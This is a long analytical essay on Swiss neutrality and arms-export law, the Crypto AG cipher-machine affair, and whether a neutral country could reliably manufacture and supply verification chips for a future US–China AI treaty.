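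Exports fell again in 2024, while most of Europe was rearming, which fits the industry's complaint better. But in November 2026 Beat Allenbach, arguing against looser rules in Journal21, wrote that exports were reaching record levels and that the best customers were Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Denmark. Switzerland had refused requests from two of these governments in 2022. Swiss companies might have sold even more without the refusals, since European demand was so high, but there is no good estimate of how much more.

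### How the Act became so strict

The Swiss government had wanted more discretion before the war. A popular initiative against arms exports to countries in civil war proposed putting stricter rules into the constitution. In March 2021 the Federal Council proposed amending the Act instead and letting the government depart from the licensing criteria in exceptional circumstances. It warned that Western countries, the industry's main customers, might become involved in armed conflicts. Parliament removed the exception and passed the rest on 1 October 2021, and the initiative's sponsors withdrew their proposal.

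Russia invaded Ukraine less than five months later, and the stricter Act took effect on 1 May 2022. According to the Bundesrat, it made Swiss export law stricter than that of EU members, which can generally approve a sale when national interests are at stake, even if their criteria would normally rule it out. The initiative's sponsors had themselves planned an exception for democracies with export controls similar to Switzerland's.

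Parliament asked for the missing power in December 2023. The government consulted cantons, parties and interest groups in 2024 and received 50 replies, 34 of them in favour. Of the 22 cantons that replied, only Geneva and Vaud opposed it. Geneva cited its role as a host of international organisations and the long tradition of Swiss neutrality.

The bill that parliament passed on 19 December 2025 went well beyond the government's draft. Opponents collected 58,767 valid signatures against it, according to the Bundeskanzlei's *Referendum gegen die Änderung vom 19. Dezember 2025 des Bundesgesetzes* (2026), more than the 50,000 needed to force a national vote. On 29 November 2026, 54.3 percent of voters approved the bill, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Hödl (2026), in *Referendum mit Abstand gewonnen*, reports turnout of about 48 percent, with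 the strongest support in eastern and central Switzerland and a no vote of more than 58 percent in the canton of Basel-Stadt.

### What the revision changes

The text of the amendment, the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesgesetz über das Kriegsmaterial* (2026), makes three main changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to re-export | Required from the buying government | Only if foreign, neutrality or security policy calls for it; generally waived for parts in international supply chains |
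| Exports to a partner state in an armed conflict | Barred | Approved, unless exceptional circumstances and Swiss interests require a refusal |
| Departures from the licensing criteria | No general power | Allowed in exceptional circumstances to protect foreign or security policy interests |

The partner states numbered 25 in the government's dispatch of February 2025 and 36 by the time of the vote. They are mostly European but include the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Argentina. The power to depart from the criteria applies to all countries. If the government uses this power for a single decision, it must inform parliament's security committees within 24 hours. The government can also use the power through an ordinance lasting up to four years, which it may extend once.

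Keaten (2026) reports in *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* that direct deliveries to Ukraine, which is not a partner state, remain prohibited. The government and part of parliament had wanted to allow resale to Ukraine, but the Swiss People's Party made its support conditional on excluding Ukraine, and the other centre-right parties gave in. The reform began with requests to help Ukraine but relaxed the rules for most other countries instead.

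The amendment does not mention Ukraine. If Denmark bought new Swiss vehicles without signing a declaration, it could presumably give them to Ukraine later without asking Switzerland. To prevent this, the Federal Council would have to cite neutrality policy and demand a declaration at the time of sale. The amendment does not release buyers from declarations they have already signed, so Germany is presumably still bound by its declaration on the Gepard ammunition.

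Switzerland may also refuse to supply friendly states in their own wars. If Russia attacked Poland, a partner state, Article 22a would no longer bar Swiss exports to Poland, but the duty of equal treatment would still apply. The government's dispatch suggests that Switzerland might then license materiel that was unsuited to the conflict or did not contribute to the partner's operations, and refers to Swiss practice during the 2003 Iraq war. That would help a company selling training equipment, but not one selling the ammunition Poland would need most.

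The Federal Council decides when the amendment takes effect and has not yet brought it into force. Bernet (2026), in *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport*, notes that it is still unclear how the rules will work in practice. Much will depend on how often officials ask for declarations.

### The arguments over the revision

The government argued mainly from the needs of the Swiss army. President Guy Parmelin said after the vote that the army needs a domestic arms industry, and that this industry cannot live on domestic orders alone and must become an indispensable part of its partners' supply chains. The Bundesrat had explained in its dispatch that a neutral country has no claim to military help, and that in a crisis foreign arms makers would serve their own governments and those governments' allies first. Switzerland could therefore expect supplies only if those countries also depended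 on Swiss parts.

Swissmem's *Security requires industrial capabilities* (2026), a fact sheet from the manufacturers' association, stresses that exports will still need authorisation, which the government may still refuse on neutrality grounds. The People's Party, which was also behind the neutrality initiative of September 2026, had supported the original draft on the grounds that it would strengthen armed neutrality and Switzerland's independence.

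Opponents worried about where the weapons would end up. The referendum committee warned on its website, kriegsmaterial-referendum.ch, that any buyer could pass Swiss weapons on to militias or lawless states without any controls. The Social Democrats (SP Schweiz) objected in their fact sheet *Revision des Kriegsmaterialgesetzes* (2025) that the new power could be used even for countries in civil war or with systematic human rights violations. The Social Democrats, Greens and Evangelical People's Party also considered it a breach of the 2021 bargain, since the initiative's sponsors had withdrawn their proposal only because parliament had removed this power. Public Eye argued in *Waffenexporte* (2026) that the change would not help Ukraine.

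The committee's warning was too strong, because the government can still demand declarations and refuse licences. But the opponents were right that these safeguards now depend largely on the government's judgement. The complaint about the 2021 bargain is also fair, though the government could answer that the war had since shown its original warning was correct.

Patrick Walder of Amnesty International Switzerland said that all European states require re-export promises from buyers of their arms. If so, Swiss conditions were not unusual, and buyers were troubled instead by Switzerland's refusal to consent when it mattered. Germany also had to approve other countries' transfers of German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine, and did so in January 2023. Switzerland could have kept the requirement and consented more freely, but neutrality law would still have been an obstacle in Ukraine's case. Parliament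 instead made it possible to exempt buyers from asking for consent.

### Sanctions on one side, no arms for the other

By 2023 Switzerland was enforcing sanctions against Russia while refusing to let Denmark give Ukraine 22 armoured vehicles. The difference follows from the law of neutrality, which restricts arms far more firmly than general trade. In the Swiss government's view, Switzerland could stop buying Russian goods and freeze Russian assets without having to do the same to Ukraine, but it could not supply arms only to Ukraine.

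Swiss law reinforced the difference. The Embargo Act let the Federal Council adopt EU sanctions by ordinance, so it could change its policy over a weekend. On arms, it could cite the War Materiel Act and tell the Germans and Danes that it had no power to agree. Swiss negotiators had no comparable law to cite in 1951, when the Americans wanted Switzerland to stop selling machine tools to the East. The War Materiel Act protected the government's position for more than four years before parliament amended it.

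Switzerland's equal treatment of the two armies was meant to avoid helping either side, but it hurt Ukraine more. Russia has a large arms industry and had little need of Swiss ammunition, while Ukraine depended heavily on military aid from other countries. Switzerland's sanctions, which neutrality law did not require, put Russia at a disadvantage instead.

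## How the disfavoured power judged neutral suppliers

Russian officials say they no longer regard Switzerland as neutral because of its sanctions and its closeness to NATO. Switzerland also kept weapons out of Ukraine, but that seems to have mattered little to them. A neutral supplier is useful to two rivals only if both believe it is neutral, and the side it has stopped supplying has the most reason to doubt it. The Soviet government also doubted the neutrality of Western Europe's neutral states, but it kept ordering from their companies.

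### Soviet doubts and Soviet orders

In his book on Soviet policy towards Austria, Mueller finds that Soviet leaders presented the country to the rest of the West as a showcase for the benefits of declaring neutrality. But communist doctrine also attached obligations to neutrality, and Soviet leaders hoped to use these to make neutral states serve Soviet policy and bring them nearer to the socialist bloc. A country that quietly followed CoCom's lists would have fallen well short of what they wanted, however strictly it kept to the Hague rules.

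The Soviet government could accept a country's neutrality without trusting the people who ran it. In 1948 its deputy high commissioner in Austria, Aleksei Zheltov, told Chancellor Leopold Figl that he was "a great enemy of the Soviet Union". In 1955 the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Austria in return for neutrality, although Figl was by then foreign minister.

The political scientist Harto Hakovirta, whom Jensen-Eriksen quotes, judged in 1987 that the neutrals' credibility in a future war was "fairly low in Soviet eyes". Archives opened since then have shown that the suspicion was well founded. Sweden had secret military ties to the West. Even in Finland, which many people believed was dominated by the Soviet Union, officials and soldiers gave the Americans photographs and information. Norwegian intelligence sent Finnish war veterans into the Soviet Union to spy on the Red Army.

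The Soviet Union still wanted neutral goods. In the 1950s it complained about Swiss restrictions and refused orders because it wanted to buy more. Eastern buyers also kept looking for Western goods in neutral countries, as the Czechoslovak authorities had done in the early 1950s. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, American officials complained that goods sent to Sweden were going on to the Eastern bloc, and they approached many Swedish companies to stop sales of embargoed American electronics.

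Distrust was not a major obstacle to buying goods like machine tools. A Soviet factory could test a Swiss lathe by cutting metal with it, and if the Swiss later refused to sell another, it would still have the first one. The factory had to trust the seller only for spare parts and future deliveries.

### The mandate that Russia refused

In March 2022 Russia put Switzerland and every EU member on its list of unfriendly states. It thus placed Switzerland in the same category as Austria, although only Switzerland had been free to decline the sanctions.

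Ukraine broke off relations with Russia after the 2022 invasion, and that summer it asked Switzerland to act as its protecting power, representing Ukrainian interests in Russia. Swissinfo reported that this needed Russia's consent. The Russian foreign ministry refused on 11 August, according to DW's *Moscow* (2022). The ministry's spokesman, Ivan Nechayev, said Switzerland had "unfortunately lost its status of a neutral state" and had joined illegal Western sanctions. He added that Switzerland could not represent Russia in Ukraine either.

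Russia did not apply this reasoning consistently. RFE/RL noted that Switzerland was then representing Russian interests in Georgia and Georgian interests in Russia. Ending that arrangement would have hurt Russia, whereas the refusal over Ukraine mainly hurt Ukrainians in Russia. The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of lost trust than Nechayev's words suggest.

Other governments hostile to the West have accepted Swiss diplomats as go-betweens when it suited them. Wong Sak Hoi recounts that Switzerland represented the United States in communist Cuba for 54 years from 1961, including during the missile crisis, and has done so in Iran since 1980. Geneva also hosted the summit between Presidents Biden and Putin in June 2021, seven years after Switzerland condemned Russia's annexation of Crimea. Relations between Switzerland and Russia had cooled by then, which the FDFA attributes to the annexation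 and to Russian cyber and espionage attacks on Swiss institutions that became public in 2018.

Russian officials became harsher towards Switzerland in the summer of 2026. On 31 July the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said that Swiss neutrality bent wherever it was convenient, towards Berlin in the 1940s and towards Kyiv and Brussels now, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Swiss Neutrality Bends Where Convenient* (2026). A month later the ambassador in Bern, Sergei Garmonin, said that Russia's trust in Switzerland as a place for important political contacts was practically exhausted, according to *Посол: доверие России к Швейцарии как площадке для переговоров почти исчерпано* (2026), from the state outlet RT. On 14 September the deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko ruled out Switzerland as a venue for talks on Ukraine. He said that its leaders were turning it into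 an associate of NATO, if not a full member, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva's *МИД: Россия не рассматривает Швейцарию как площадку для переговоров по Украине* (2026).

All three statements came in the two months before the Swiss voted on the neutrality initiative, whose supporters made a similar complaint about NATO. Russian officials may have hoped to influence the vote or to discourage further sanctions. They can drop an objection to Geneva whenever a meeting there suits them, so their public statements are a poor guide to where Russian diplomats will go.

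China has been more willing to meet in Switzerland. Its negotiators held tariff talks with the Americans in Geneva in May 2025, when Switzerland had been applying EU sanctions on Russia for more than three years. But countries need to trust a host less than a supplier, because delegations bring their own equipment and leave after a few days. China was more cautious about Swiss cipher machines. Neither China nor the Soviet Union ever bought from Crypto AG, the leading Swiss maker, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020).

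### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG made machines that governments used to encrypt messages to and from their embassies and ministries. Its founder, the Swedish inventor Boris Hagelin, had designed the M-209, the US Army's standard front-line cipher machine in the Second World War. From the 1950s his company built its machines in Switzerland.

In 1951, the year of the Swiss government's gentlemen's agreement on exports, Hagelin met the American codebreaker William Friedman at a club in Washington. They reportedly laid the basis for a "gentlemen's understanding" that gave the United States some control over the company's machines. In February 1955 Friedman travelled to the company's headquarters in Zug with a proposal that the US government's board for communications intelligence had approved. Hagelin accepted immediately. The National Security Archive (2020), a research institute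 in Washington that has published many of the documents, describes this as probably the first agreement to deliberately limit the security of the machines for certain customers. Friedman's report on the trip implies that countries not aligned with NATO could buy the C-52 but not the more secure CX-52.

Nobody has established exactly how the two men weakened the CX-52 for some of its buyers. Friedman's papers suggest that they used the manuals. Two governments could own the same machine but follow different instructions, and American codebreakers could more easily read the messages of the one with the worse instructions. Friedman prepared an instruction booklet for the CX-52 himself instead of leaving it to the company.

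By 1957 the company, itself based in a neutral country, was developing a new line of machines with three levels of security. The best protection was for "west-oriented countries". "Friendly neutral countries", such as Finland, would get weaker protection. The third level was for countries of doubtful orientation or leaning towards the Soviet bloc, including Indonesia, India, Egypt and the whole Near East. Secret marks on the manuals would show which level they were for.

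Hagelin increasingly resented the arrangement because it hurt his ability to compete with the German company Siemens. When he retired in 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto AG. Each held half of the shares from 12 June 1970, according to Crypto Museum, a Dutch website on the history of cipher machines. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the owners' names, and Siemens provided technical and business support. The agencies shared the profits, and sales exceeded 51 million francs in 1975.

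DW reports that more than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, while the historians Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring count over sixty. The two counts may cover different periods. The customers included Iran, Saudi Arabia, many states in South America and Africa, and the Vatican. Western European countries such as Italy, Spain and neutral Ireland were targets too. During the Falklands War the CIA and the BND passed intercepted Argentine messages to Britain, and in 1986 intercepts from the Libyan embassy in East Berlin let President Reagan blame Libya for bombing a discotheque in West Berlin.

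The operation outlasted the Cold War. The BND sold its share of Crypto AG to the CIA in 1993, and from 30 June 1994 the CIA was the sole owner. It dissolved the company in 2018. On 11 February 2020 the German broadcaster ZDF, the *Washington Post* and Swiss television revealed the operation, drawing on a leaked internal CIA history.

### What Swiss authorities knew

Two days later the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, opened an inquiry. It questioned 32 current and former officials and published its findings in November as *Fall Crypto AG* (2020). According to the report, the Swiss federal police received a remarkably accurate tip as early as 1977. Crypto AG's former head of research and development told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for foreign customers.

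The police asked the army's signals office for help. In April 1979 it recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad, but it only got one in 1982, from a neighbouring country. It found that the machine's circuits did not match the description in the manual, but reported a year later that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The police had already shelved the idea of a criminal investigation in 1980, and the signals office turned its attention to the machines Switzerland itself was using.

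In 1988 the authorities discovered that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to buy machines from Crypto AG through third parties. The services may have wanted to use the machines, or to study them so they could read other countries' messages. Someone inside the company gave the federal police details of suspicious orders and lists of customers. The reports stopped when the responsible officer left, and the police apparently forgot about them.

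Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for espionage in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing of the scheme. The company dismissed him after his return, and the press took up the story. In 1994 the federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any tampering, and the police traced the company's ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. In their final report of May 1995 they conceded that they had not identified the owners.

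Swiss foreign intelligence had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. But it told the police that it had no indication of foreign services behind the company. It collected technical details and customer lists so that it could itself read messages sent on the machines. After becoming a civilian agency in 2001, it secured lasting access to this information with the Americans' consent.

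Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew about the operation. In 2017 the director of its successor, the Federal Intelligence Service, refused to accept a written note about it. According to the GPDel, the intelligence service did not tell any defence minister about the operation until August 2019. The CIA history claims that an earlier minister, Kaspar Villiger, heard the truth in the 1990s from a member of parliament on Crypto AG's board. Villiger told the inquiry that he did not remember this, the board member denied having known who the owners were, and the GPDel could not establish whether the conversation took place.

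The delegation concluded that Swiss authorities shared responsibility for Crypto AG's activities, because Swiss and American intelligence had acted by mutual agreement. It considered the cooperation legal but thought ministers should have been told.

In *Fall Crypto AG* (Bundesrat, 2021), its reply to the inquiry, the Swiss government maintained that Article 9 of the Hague Convention did not apply because the case did not involve state restrictions on belligerents. It also denied that the case had damaged Swiss credibility abroad, noting that other states had hardly reacted. But those states may have said little because Crypto AG no longer existed in 2020 and because a government gains little by announcing that foreign agencies have been reading its messages.

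Scholars disagree about whether the affair violated neutrality. The international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann calls it a clear breach of neutrality law, because a permanently neutral state may not act almost automatically as one side's ally. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel replies that the question matters only if the authorities knew, according to Swissinfo. The Falklands War fits Diggelmann's description best, since weakened Swiss machines helped one belligerent against another. But the inquiry found no reliable Swiss knowledge of the scheme until 1993, eleven years after that war. After that, Goetschel's condition is at least partly met, because Swiss intelligence knew, although the government did not.

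### Machines that buyers could not check

Having the machines in their own buildings did not protect Crypto AG's customers. To find the weakness, they needed a reliable description of how the machine was supposed to work and cryptologists who could recognise a deliberately poor design. The Swiss signals office studied a machine for about a year and still could not decide whether it had a weakness. If the weakness was in the manual, as it probably was with the CX-52, a buyer could have taken the machine apart and found nothing wrong with it.

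Swiss authorities were much better placed. According to the GPDel, every check confirmed that Crypto AG had never sold them weak machines. The authorities could examine the equipment and even influence its design, which the delegation thinks is possible only when the supplier develops and builds its products in Switzerland. Even so, another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold insecure machines to federal agencies, including the intelligence services, and to at least two private companies, one of them the bank UBS. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) says the defence ministry learned of this between 2002 and 2008 and fixed the problem.

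A foreign customer could not have relied on the Swiss to inspect the machines on its behalf. The GPDel notes that checking a cipher machine takes the same skills as breaking it. When Swiss intelligence learned of the weaknesses in Crypto AG's exports, it used them to read other countries' messages and did not warn the buyers, and any inspector working for a single government would be tempted to do the same.

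The Crypto AG case limits how far a customer can rely on the host government's word. If a foreign government had asked the Swiss defence minister in 2005 whether the company's machines were safe, he could have vouched for them in good faith while his own intelligence service was using their weaknesses. American intelligence had dealt privately with the owner, so the company's capture did not begin as Swiss policy, and the inquiry found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police. The case involves only one company and does not prove that other Swiss exporters had hidden owners.

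When the delegation reported, Swiss law still allowed the intelligence service and a foreign partner to jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries. The delegation did not propose a ban, but it wanted ministers to weigh the political consequences before any such operation began. It also asked the government to decide how much freedom the defence ministry should have in these operations.

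## What a neutral host could promise for AI treaty chips

The governments that bought Crypto AG's machines could not tell whether the machines kept their messages secret. Rival powers that signed a treaty on AI would face a similar problem with verification chips, which would let each power check how the others use their computers. No such treaty exists yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail how states could verify one. A neutral country that made the chips would have to convince the rivals that the chips had no hidden weaknesses and that it would keep supplying them.

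### What the chips would do

Companies train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is, but not what its chips are computing. If a treaty banned certain kinds of training, each government would want proof that its rival obeyed, but neither would let the other freely inspect its models and data.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes a way around this in which data centres would log what their chips did and inspectors would re-run a fraction of the work on hardware that both sides trusted. A different result would suggest that the log was false. The inspected state would have to be sure that this hardware did not leak its secrets, and the other state that it did not let forbidden work pass.

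*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. Its core, a "guarantee processor", would confirm that the chip had followed the rules, or stop it from breaking them, without revealing what the chip was computing. If every new AI chip had to carry one, the factory would have to supply both great powers for as long as the treaty lasted.

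*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features built into chips as one of six ways to check compliance. States could also attach monitoring devices to the connections between chips, measure power use, interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. A treaty that combined several of these methods could survive a gap in chip deliveries. But the hardware methods can probably be circumvented until engineers make much more progress.

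### Why rivals might want a neutral factory

A government that bought verification chips from its rival would worry about hidden weaknesses, and inspecting the finished chips would not rule them out. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in an advanced chip without destroying it. Taking a few dozen chips apart would not show that the rest were safe, because there is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors can check simpler chips with larger features, but these are slower. For advanced chips, the two powers would have to cooperate on production or watch it closely.

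Researchers have written much more about neutral data centres and inspectors than about chip factories on neutral ground, though such a factory looks like a natural compromise. Harack and colleagues consider a neutral state one of the best places for a data centre where rivals would carry out verification. They also mention recording network traffic with three devices, one from each side and one from a credible third party, and raising an alarm if the three disagreed. A neutral manufacturer could supply the third device. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique makes chip production secure enough, and suggests that neutral authorities verify it. Those authorities could work in a factory in any country. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification and enforcement mechanisms, does not assess legal, commercial or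 sovereignty problems, which are the ones a neutral host would face.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how an international body could supervise production. Staff from each major bloc would be present in the factory. The factory's machines could be locked to the approved design until a representative of the body released them. Independent testers would check every guarantee processor. Each customer would receive a random selection of devices, so nobody could steer a tampered batch to a particular country.

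Inspectors would also examine perhaps one in a thousand finished devices much more thoroughly. If someone slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, the chance that this sample would include at least one is about 63 percent (1 − 0.999^1000). For 100 tampered devices, it is just under 10 percent. Aarne and Petrie note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model, so sampling cannot replace people watching the production line.

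Some designs would not need a common manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a monitoring device in which no single processor has to be trusted by both sides, so it does not matter who makes each one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, relies on existing components that states could install within weeks or months. It treats any chip made outside a state's own borders as untrusted by that state. By that standard, the United States should trust a Swiss chip no more than a Chinese one. *If you can't trust, then verify*, a forum post, likewise describes mutually trusted chips as probably not viable.

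These are serious objections to a neutral factory as a way of making chips trustworthy. If both powers supervised every stage of production, the factory's location would add little to their confidence in the chips. The location would still matter for supply, because the host government can stop exports. Washington could order an American factory to stop deliveries to China, but it would have to persuade or force the Swiss government to stop them from a factory in Switzerland.

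### Neutral countries under current chip controls

The United States has given little weight to neutrality in its controls on AI chips. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It exempted 18 allies and partners from its country limits on advanced chips and capped most other countries at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 leading chips each through 2027, with some exceptions. Switzerland and Austria were capped. The 18 exempt countries included Ireland, which is also neutral, and Sweden and Finland, which had recently joined NATO. They did not include Poland or Portugal, although both are NATO members.

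Neutrality therefore neither guaranteed access to chips nor ruled it out. Switzerland had no say in the list, which American officials could change at any time. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The cap would hardly have hindered a small verification centre in Switzerland, but it could have prevented the country from hosting the larger neutral data centres that Harack and colleagues also discuss, where states would train and run AI models.

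American controls continued after the withdrawal. Baker and colleagues wrote that summer that the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. These methods could be ready in about a year, and American officials, exporters or accredited auditors could do the checking. In Switzerland, Article 271 would bar American officials from checking chips on site without permission, and an auditor acting for them might need permission too.

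Switzerland's own Goods Control Act also requires licences for exports of listed dual-use goods. The lists largely follow those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser successor to CoCom that includes the United States and Russia but not China. They cover some advanced chips, chip-making equipment and many products with strong encryption, so a verification chip could well need a Swiss export licence. If so, Swiss officials would already have the legal means to delay a delivery.

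### A demand to stop deliveries

Imagine that the United States and China sign a treaty requiring a guarantee processor on every new AI chip, and that a factory near Zurich supplies both. Three years later, American officials suspect that China is hiding a data centre and ask Switzerland to stop deliveries to China until the matter is resolved. China could make the same demand about the United States, and it has its own leverage, for example as a supplier of gallium and other materials used in electronics.

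How much the stop would hurt China depends on the treaty. If the treaty banned AI chips without guarantee processors, 100,000 undelivered processors would leave 100,000 AI chips idle. If it allowed China to use unverified chips in the meantime, China could keep building data centres, and the Americans would know less about them. The Americans would therefore have much more reason to demand a stop if the treaty banned unverified chips.

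The United States opposed the trade it tried to stop during the Cold War, but in this case it would have signed a treaty providing for the chip deliveries. To stop them lawfully, it would probably argue that China had broken the treaty first, since international law lets a party to a two-state treaty suspend it after a material breach by the other. Switzerland would then face pressure to act on an accusation it might be unable to check.

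### Equipment and foreign parts

A chip factory needs spare parts, chemicals and service engineers long after it opens. Harack and colleagues point out that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. A simple guarantee processor might not require these machines. A factory using older technology would have more suppliers, but it would probably still need some American equipment.

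The closest precedent is from the 1980s, when the US government delayed equipment for the Austrian chip plant and lost little by doing so. The treaty factory, however, would make American and Chinese chips on the same machines, so withholding parts would eventually stop the supply of chips to both countries. The US government might still withhold them if it had a large stock of chips or cared more about slowing China than about supplying new American data centres.

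A treaty would not necessarily protect a neutral host's supply of chip-making equipment. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI*, a draft treaty article on chip production, presumes approval for sales of AI chips between parties but not for sales of the equipment to make them, because a country could join, build up its own chip supply chain and then withdraw. This is a sensible precaution against a would-be AI power, but a neutral host would need a written exception for the treaty factory.

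The United States could also claim control over exports of the finished chips. It used re-export control to keep Sweden from selling the Viggen to India, and it never accepted the Swiss component rule. Under current American rules, even a foreign chip without American parts can need an American licence if its maker used American software or equipment. In 2020 the United States used a rule of this kind to stop the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC from supplying the Chinese company Huawei. A chip designed and made entirely in Switzerland could therefore still need an American licence.

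The Viggen is a weaker precedent here because the United States had never agreed to that sale. The treaty could record American consent to all deliveries to China. That consent would have to last as long as the treaty, since a Swiss factory would gain little from a licence that American officials could revoke. Congress could still override the consent in American law with a later statute, but the United States would then be breaking its international obligations.

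### Quiet pressure on the licensing office

In 1951 the Swiss and Swedish governments restricted their exports through informal promises, which they could hide from the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's study of Swiss export controls, the 1982 foreign trade law let the Federal Council act quickly by restricting exports first and reporting to parliament within six months. Parliament then decided whether to keep the restriction. Because the law dealt with harm from foreign measures, an American threat against Swiss industry could have given the Council legal grounds to comply.

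Such an arrangement would be much harder to keep secret at a treaty factory. Swedish companies could tell a buyer in Warsaw that they were short of raw materials, but Chinese staff in the factory would see finished chips waiting in the warehouse. China could respond at once, perhaps by suspending inspections of its data centres. Swiss officials could therefore warn the Americans that stopping deliveries might bring down the whole treaty, an argument their predecessors did not have in 1951.

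A long security review of one shipment would be harder to challenge than an open refusal. Officials could say they were only checking the paperwork, and the Chinese might not be able to prove otherwise for months.

### Sanctions on the operator

The United States could bypass the Swiss government and threaten the company that ran the factory. The ball-bearing maker SKF and the bank Raiffeisen both gave in to such American pressure, and a large chip maker with American customers would probably do the same. A company that made only treaty chips would have less to lose, but it would still need banks, insurers and suppliers, which secondary sanctions could scare off.

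Unlike Raiffeisen, which had no treaty to rely on, the factory would be carrying out an agreement that the United States had signed. The parties could also have an international organisation run the factory, since it would be awkward for the United States to sanction a body it belonged to. But the organisation's suppliers would still be exposed to sanctions.

The operator could also face penalties from the other side. A Russian court ordered Raiffeisen's subsidiary to pay heavy damages, and China could likewise punish a chip company that obeyed the Americans. If both powers threatened the operator, it would probably give in to the one that could hurt it more, whatever the treaty required.

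### If a party goes to war

The law of neutrality requires Switzerland to treat belligerents equally, but not the parties to an AI treaty. If the United States and China went to war with each other, Switzerland could let private companies supply both or stop them from supplying either. But if China were instead fighting a country outside the treaty, and Switzerland decided that the chips were war material, it could meet its duty by cutting off both China and that country while deliveries to the United States continued.

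It is unclear whether guarantee processors would count as war material. They restrict what AI chips can do, but under a strict treaty an army could not use new AI chips without them. The Swiss government has judged such questions by the needs of the particular conflict, as it did with oil for Yugoslavia, so China could not be sure in advance how it would decide. The factory's ownership would matter too, because a state-owned plant might not be free to supply war material to either belligerent.

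If the War Materiel Act covered the chips, Swiss law would also favour the Americans once the 2026 revision took effect, because the United States is a partner state and China is not.

Switzerland's refusal to let Germany pass on Gepard ammunition showed that it can hold to its arms law even against friendly governments. It had never promised Germany that permission, but it would have promised to deliver the treaty chips. Parliament could exempt the chips from the War Materiel Act in advance. The two powers could also agree in the treaty not to treat deliveries as a breach of neutrality, but this would not bind a third country at war with one of them.

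### How Vienna came to host the nuclear inspectors

Since 1957, Austria has hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Rathkolb shows that Austria's bid to host the agency depended mainly on American support, and that neutrality alone was not enough.

President Eisenhower had proposed the agency in December 1953, and American experts dominated the negotiations over it. In April 1956, less than six months after Austria declared its neutrality, its ambassador in Washington, Karl Gruber, told the Americans that Austria wanted the agency to be based in Vienna. He hinted that the Hofburg and Schönbrunn palaces could provide the space. The British did not trust Austrian neutrality. UN officials preferred Geneva, and Lewis Strauss, who headed the American atomic energy authority, reportedly wanted the agency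 in Washington.

The Americans did not commit themselves at first. In 1956 Austrian diplomats failed to get the agency's seat settled in the talks on its statute, but they secured its first general conference for Vienna. Early in 1957 support for moving that conference to Geneva grew among UN officials and in the Soviet Union. The move would also have weakened Vienna's claim to the agency. The Austrians appealed to the State Department, where two of the officials responsible knew Austria from the occupation. In July American experts made sure the plan for Vienna would hold, and in October, after a generous offer of space, the city was chosen as the agency's seat.

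Rathkolb thinks Austria's main advantage in seeking to host the International Atomic Energy Agency was that it recognised the American claim to leadership in atomic matters earlier and more clearly than others did. The Soviet Union accepted Vienna as the seat, and also accepted an American, Sterling Cole, as the first director general, although many members wanted someone from a neutral country. A host can therefore be acceptable to both sides even if it owes its position largely to one of them.

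But the Soviet Union did not rely on Austria for supplies. Austria provided offices and a safe place to meet, and the agency could have moved its staff and files elsewhere if relations had broken down. A chip factory would be much harder to move, and its host could withhold something both powers needed. Austria depended on others for nuclear material. Under an agreement of January 1959, the United States lent it 50 kilograms of uranium and gave it $350,000 towards a research reactor.

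The IAEA's work is also an imperfect model for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but AI chips give off no such signal. The nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps.

### Immunities and inspection rights

A host-state agreement could give the chip factory some of the protections that the IAEA has in Vienna. Switzerland could promise not to enter the premises without permission or seize the machines. It could also exempt treaty deliveries from export licensing, so that officials could not delay them by holding up a licence. The exemption would be a good defence against pressure on the licensing office, but the agreement would bind only Switzerland. It could not make an American company send a spare part or a bank handle a payment.

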